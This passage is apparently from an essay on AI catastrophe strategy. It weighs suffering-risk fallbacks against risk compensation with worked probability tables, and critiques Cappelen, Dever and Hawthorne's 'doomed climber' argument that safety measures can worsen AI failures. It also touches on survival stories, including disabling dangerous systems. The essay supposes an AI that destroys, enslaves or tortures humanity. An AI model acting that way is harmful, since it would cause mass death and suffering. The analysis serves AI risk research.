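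Some people who control the probability of failure are altruistic, so s-risk fallbacks could lead to risk compensation. Some employees may object to a release mainly because they fear an s-risk, and a good fallback could remove their objection. A funder might decide that the worst outcomes are under control and give less to alignment research. A regulator might be more willing to approve a system after hearing that its worst failures are now less likely, without checking whether failures overall are too.

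### Less suffering but more failures

Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of failing, and one failure in 100 is an s-risk. A fallback halves that share to one in 200, but people become less careful and the chance of failure rises to 11%. The chance of an s-risk falls from 0.1% to 0.055%, while the chance of any other failure, such as extinction, rises from 9.9% to 10.9%.

Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse an s-risk is than an ordinary failure, which the table counts as a loss of 100. The last column gives the highest probability of failure at which the fallback is still worth having.

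| How many times worse an s-risk is | Expected loss before | Expected loss after | Highest acceptable probability of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no worse) | 10 | 11 | 10% |
| 10 | 10.9 | 11.5 | 10.4% |
| 100 | 19.9 | 16.4 | 13.3% |
| 1,000 | 109.9 | 65.9 | 18.3% |

The fallback does more harm than good unless an s-risk is at least about 23 times as bad as an ordinary failure. Someone who cares only about human survival will reject it, because it raises the chance of extinction by one percentage point and has no benefit that they value.

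Someone who thinks that only suffering matters, and that ordinary failures cause little suffering, will accept the measure because the chance of the outcome they fear has fallen by 45%. They would accept any probability of failure up to 20%.

The calculation is harder for a utilitarian who gives equal weight to happiness and suffering. Extinction eliminates the happiness of a good future, and an s-risk does the same but also adds suffering. The ratio exceeds 23 only if that suffering would be more than about 22 times as great as the lost happiness. People who share this moral view can still disagree about the fallback because they expect different futures.

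With the prevention curve used above, the probability of failure rises from 10% to 11% only if the people in charge think an s-risk is about 54 times as bad as another failure. The result is better by their standards, but worse by the standards of anyone who puts that ratio below 23, including anyone who cares only about extinction. A developer who thinks the two kinds of failure are equally bad wouldn't respond at all, so even the people who care most about extinction would have no reason to object.

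People with different moral views could agree to combine the fallback with more prevention. If those who want the fallback also funded enough extra prevention to keep the probability of failure at 10%, the chance of an s-risk would fall to 0.05% and nobody would face a higher chance of extinction. Gloor's claim that hardly anyone could object to such measures would then be right.

### The doomed climber

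The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) argue in *AI Safety* that safety measures can do harm even if nobody becomes less careful. They ask readers to imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. Giving her the chalk would be wrong because it won't prevent the fall but will help her climb higher first, so she might die instead of breaking a few bones.

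They think AI safety could work like the chalk. Their argument has four premises:

- AI will certainly fail at some point. They count an event as a failure if it directly causes at least 10,000 deaths.
- The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to be.
- Safety measures raise the level of power we should expect AI to have at its first failure.
- We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

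If all four are true, we shouldn't make AI safer. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne present this as a puzzle, because the reasoning seems sound but the conclusion is hard to believe. They don't apply the argument to all safety measures. Sterilising surgical instruments, for example, doesn't make them more dangerous in future.

Others also support the second premise. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of speakers' reasoning about AI risk, identifies three who argue that more capable systems can do more damage when they fail.

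The third premise doesn't apply to every kind of safety measure. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one commenter objected that many safety advocates mainly want to pause AI development, which would be more like stopping the climber than giving her chalk. Another thought the argument assumed its conclusion. A third accepted that the criticism applied to their own alignment methods, but said companies seem to be rushing ahead without any promising methods. If so, the companies will continue whether or not anyone gives them such methods.

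Optimists reject the first premise because they think safety can improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne give three reasons to doubt this. Safety measures depend on people, computer code and physical switches, which all sometimes fail. Near-perfect safety is also much harder to achieve than destruction, just as the centre of a dartboard is much harder to hit than the board. And even if safety and danger grow at the same rate on average, safety will sometimes fall behind, and these lapses will do more damage the later they happen.

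These are good reasons to expect failures, but they don't make one certain. If the yearly risk falls quickly enough, the total chance of failure can stay well below 100%, even over unlimited time.

### Nets instead of chalk

A fallback is more like a net under the climber than chalk. Cappelen and colleagues accept that ordinary measures to limit damage can be valuable, such as developing an antiviral for someone an AI is about to infect, unless they encourage faster development of more powerful AI. They also describe handles fixed to the rock, which make a fall less likely and give the climber something to grab if she falls. The handles could be worth having even if they let her climb higher.

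They doubt that measures to make AI failures less severe would do much against a final catastrophe, because damage can be easy to cause but extremely hard to undo, and deaths can't be reversed. They also argue that limiting damage could change when AI fails. It might delay a failure until AI was more powerful, or make both very early and very late failures more likely. If damage rises steeply with time, the extra harm from late failures would outweigh the reduced harm from early ones.

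Suppose the damage from a failure equals the square of the number of years before it happens. A failure in year 10 then does 100 units of damage. Delaying it to year 12 raises the damage to 144, and making it equally likely in year 5 or year 15 raises the average to 125. A fallback that caused the delay would have to cut the damage by more than about 31% to be worthwhile, and one that caused the spread in timing would have to cut it by more than 20%. A fallback that halves the damage would be worthwhile in either case.

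Their worry is stronger if the fallback stops working as AI becomes more powerful. If the fallback halves the damage in year 5 but does nothing in year 15, the average loss is about 119, which is worse than having no fallback. This gives developers another reason to find out which systems a fallback could still contain.

### Whether failure has to be certain

The argument about chalk depends heavily on the first premise. Suppose there is a 20% chance each year that AI has its first failure, and a safety measure cuts this to 5%. A failure does 1 unit of harm in the first year and more in each later year. The table includes only the first failure.

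| How the cost of a failure grows | How long the danger lasts | Expected loss without the safety measure | Expected loss with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 1 each year | For ever | 5 | 20 |
| By 1 each year | Ten years | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| Doubles each year | Ten years | 36 | 34 |
| Triples each year | Ten years | 906 | 956 |

In the first row, failure is certain sooner or later and the safety measure is harmful, as Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue. In the second row, the danger ends after ten years, perhaps because researchers solve the problem or governments ban further development. The measure still makes any failure that happens worse, with an average loss of 5.1 instead of 3.8. But it lowers the chance of any failure from 89% to 40%, so it reduces the expected loss.

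The last row is more favourable to their argument. Failure is no longer certain, but the damage grows so quickly that the safety measure still does harm. But damage can't keep tripling. Once a failure would kill everyone, a more powerful AI could do much more harm only by causing something worse than extinction. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne themselves mention that an AI could enslave and torture people instead of killing them. A fallback against s-risks would therefore weaken their second premise by limiting how bad a late failure could be.

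The definition of failure creates a further difficulty. It is fairly plausible that AI will eventually cause an accident that kills 10,000 people, which humanity would survive and could learn from, but much less certain that it will cause one that kills everyone.

The final version of the paper came out in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025. Published replies seem to have focused instead on a companion paper, *AI Survival Stories* (2025), by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne. *AI Survival Stories* describes four ways humanity might survive: scientific barriers, a ban on more powerful AI, successful alignment, or reliable ways to detect and disable dangerous systems. Survival depends partly on whether these four protections would fail independently. Dung and Mai ask the same question about alignment methods.

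Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, finds this approach refreshing because it starts by assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then looks for ways out. Svarc (2025), in *Defending Alignment*, objects that the companion paper does not show that powerful AI would come into destructive conflict with humans. Countries, for example, have conflicting goals but do not always destroy each other.

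Cappelen and colleagues reply that countries deter each other because they are similarly powerful, while humans and a superintelligent AI would not be. They add that over thousands of years, the period they consider, even conflict between countries could cause extinction. This makes failure more likely but not certain.

### Whether a small early failure prevents a large one

Even if failure is certain, the first failure may be the wrong one to worry about. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne describe a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000. Someone can save only the village. The first attack will then be the one on the town, which is much worse, but saving the village still saves 2,000 lives.

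They answer that nobody can be sure the later disasters will happen whatever we do, and that destroying the village might lead people to protect the town. They also suggest that saving people from early accidents could bring the final one closer, because AI that seems safe will attract more funding and develop faster. This is risk compensation by investors, and a fallback could also cause it.

The comparison with the climber leaves out this problem, because she has to start again from the ground after a fall. AI developers would still have their chips, their research and usually their models, so they could continue from where they stopped. An early failure keeps AI from reaching a more dangerous level only if it makes people stop, slow down or become more careful, so the case for accepting one depends on people learning from it.

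Yet Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne are sceptical about learning when others use it to defend safety measures. One possible defence is that it is worth letting the climber get higher because a more serious first failure would teach more. They reply that if chalk makes one climb worse, it makes every climb worse, and that institutions may apply the lessons too slowly to keep up with AI. They call it somewhat naive to hope that one serious failure would end all climbing, although they admit they have no decisive argument against it. But it is hard to see why people would learn enough from a small failure if they learn so little from a large one.

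People have abandoned some technologies after accidents and kept others. The Hindenburg disaster in 1937 helped end passenger travel by airship, but no country has banned cars, even though more than a million people die on the roads each year. *AI Survival Stories* recommends using AI accidents to win support for a ban on more powerful systems. In reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues say this means working hard for a ban after an accident, and doesn't justify causing accidents or allowing them to happen. The distinction is sensible, because campaigners can prepare a proposal in advance without making an accident more likely.

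A fallback could let people learn from a failure that would otherwise have been final. Suppose developers build two systems, one after the other, each with a 10% chance of failing. Without a fallback, the chance of a final catastrophe is 19%. A fallback that contains half of all failures cuts it to 9.75%. If people also refused to build the second system after a contained failure of the first, the chance would fall only slightly further, to 9.5%, because the first system usually doesn't fail and so gives them no failure to learn from.

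Learning matters much more if Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne are right that failure is certain. If both systems were sure to fail, the same fallback would leave a 75% chance of a final catastrophe without learning and 50% with it. But learning would lower the risk only if people treated the contained failure as a reason to stop, and they could just as easily take it as proof that the fallback works.
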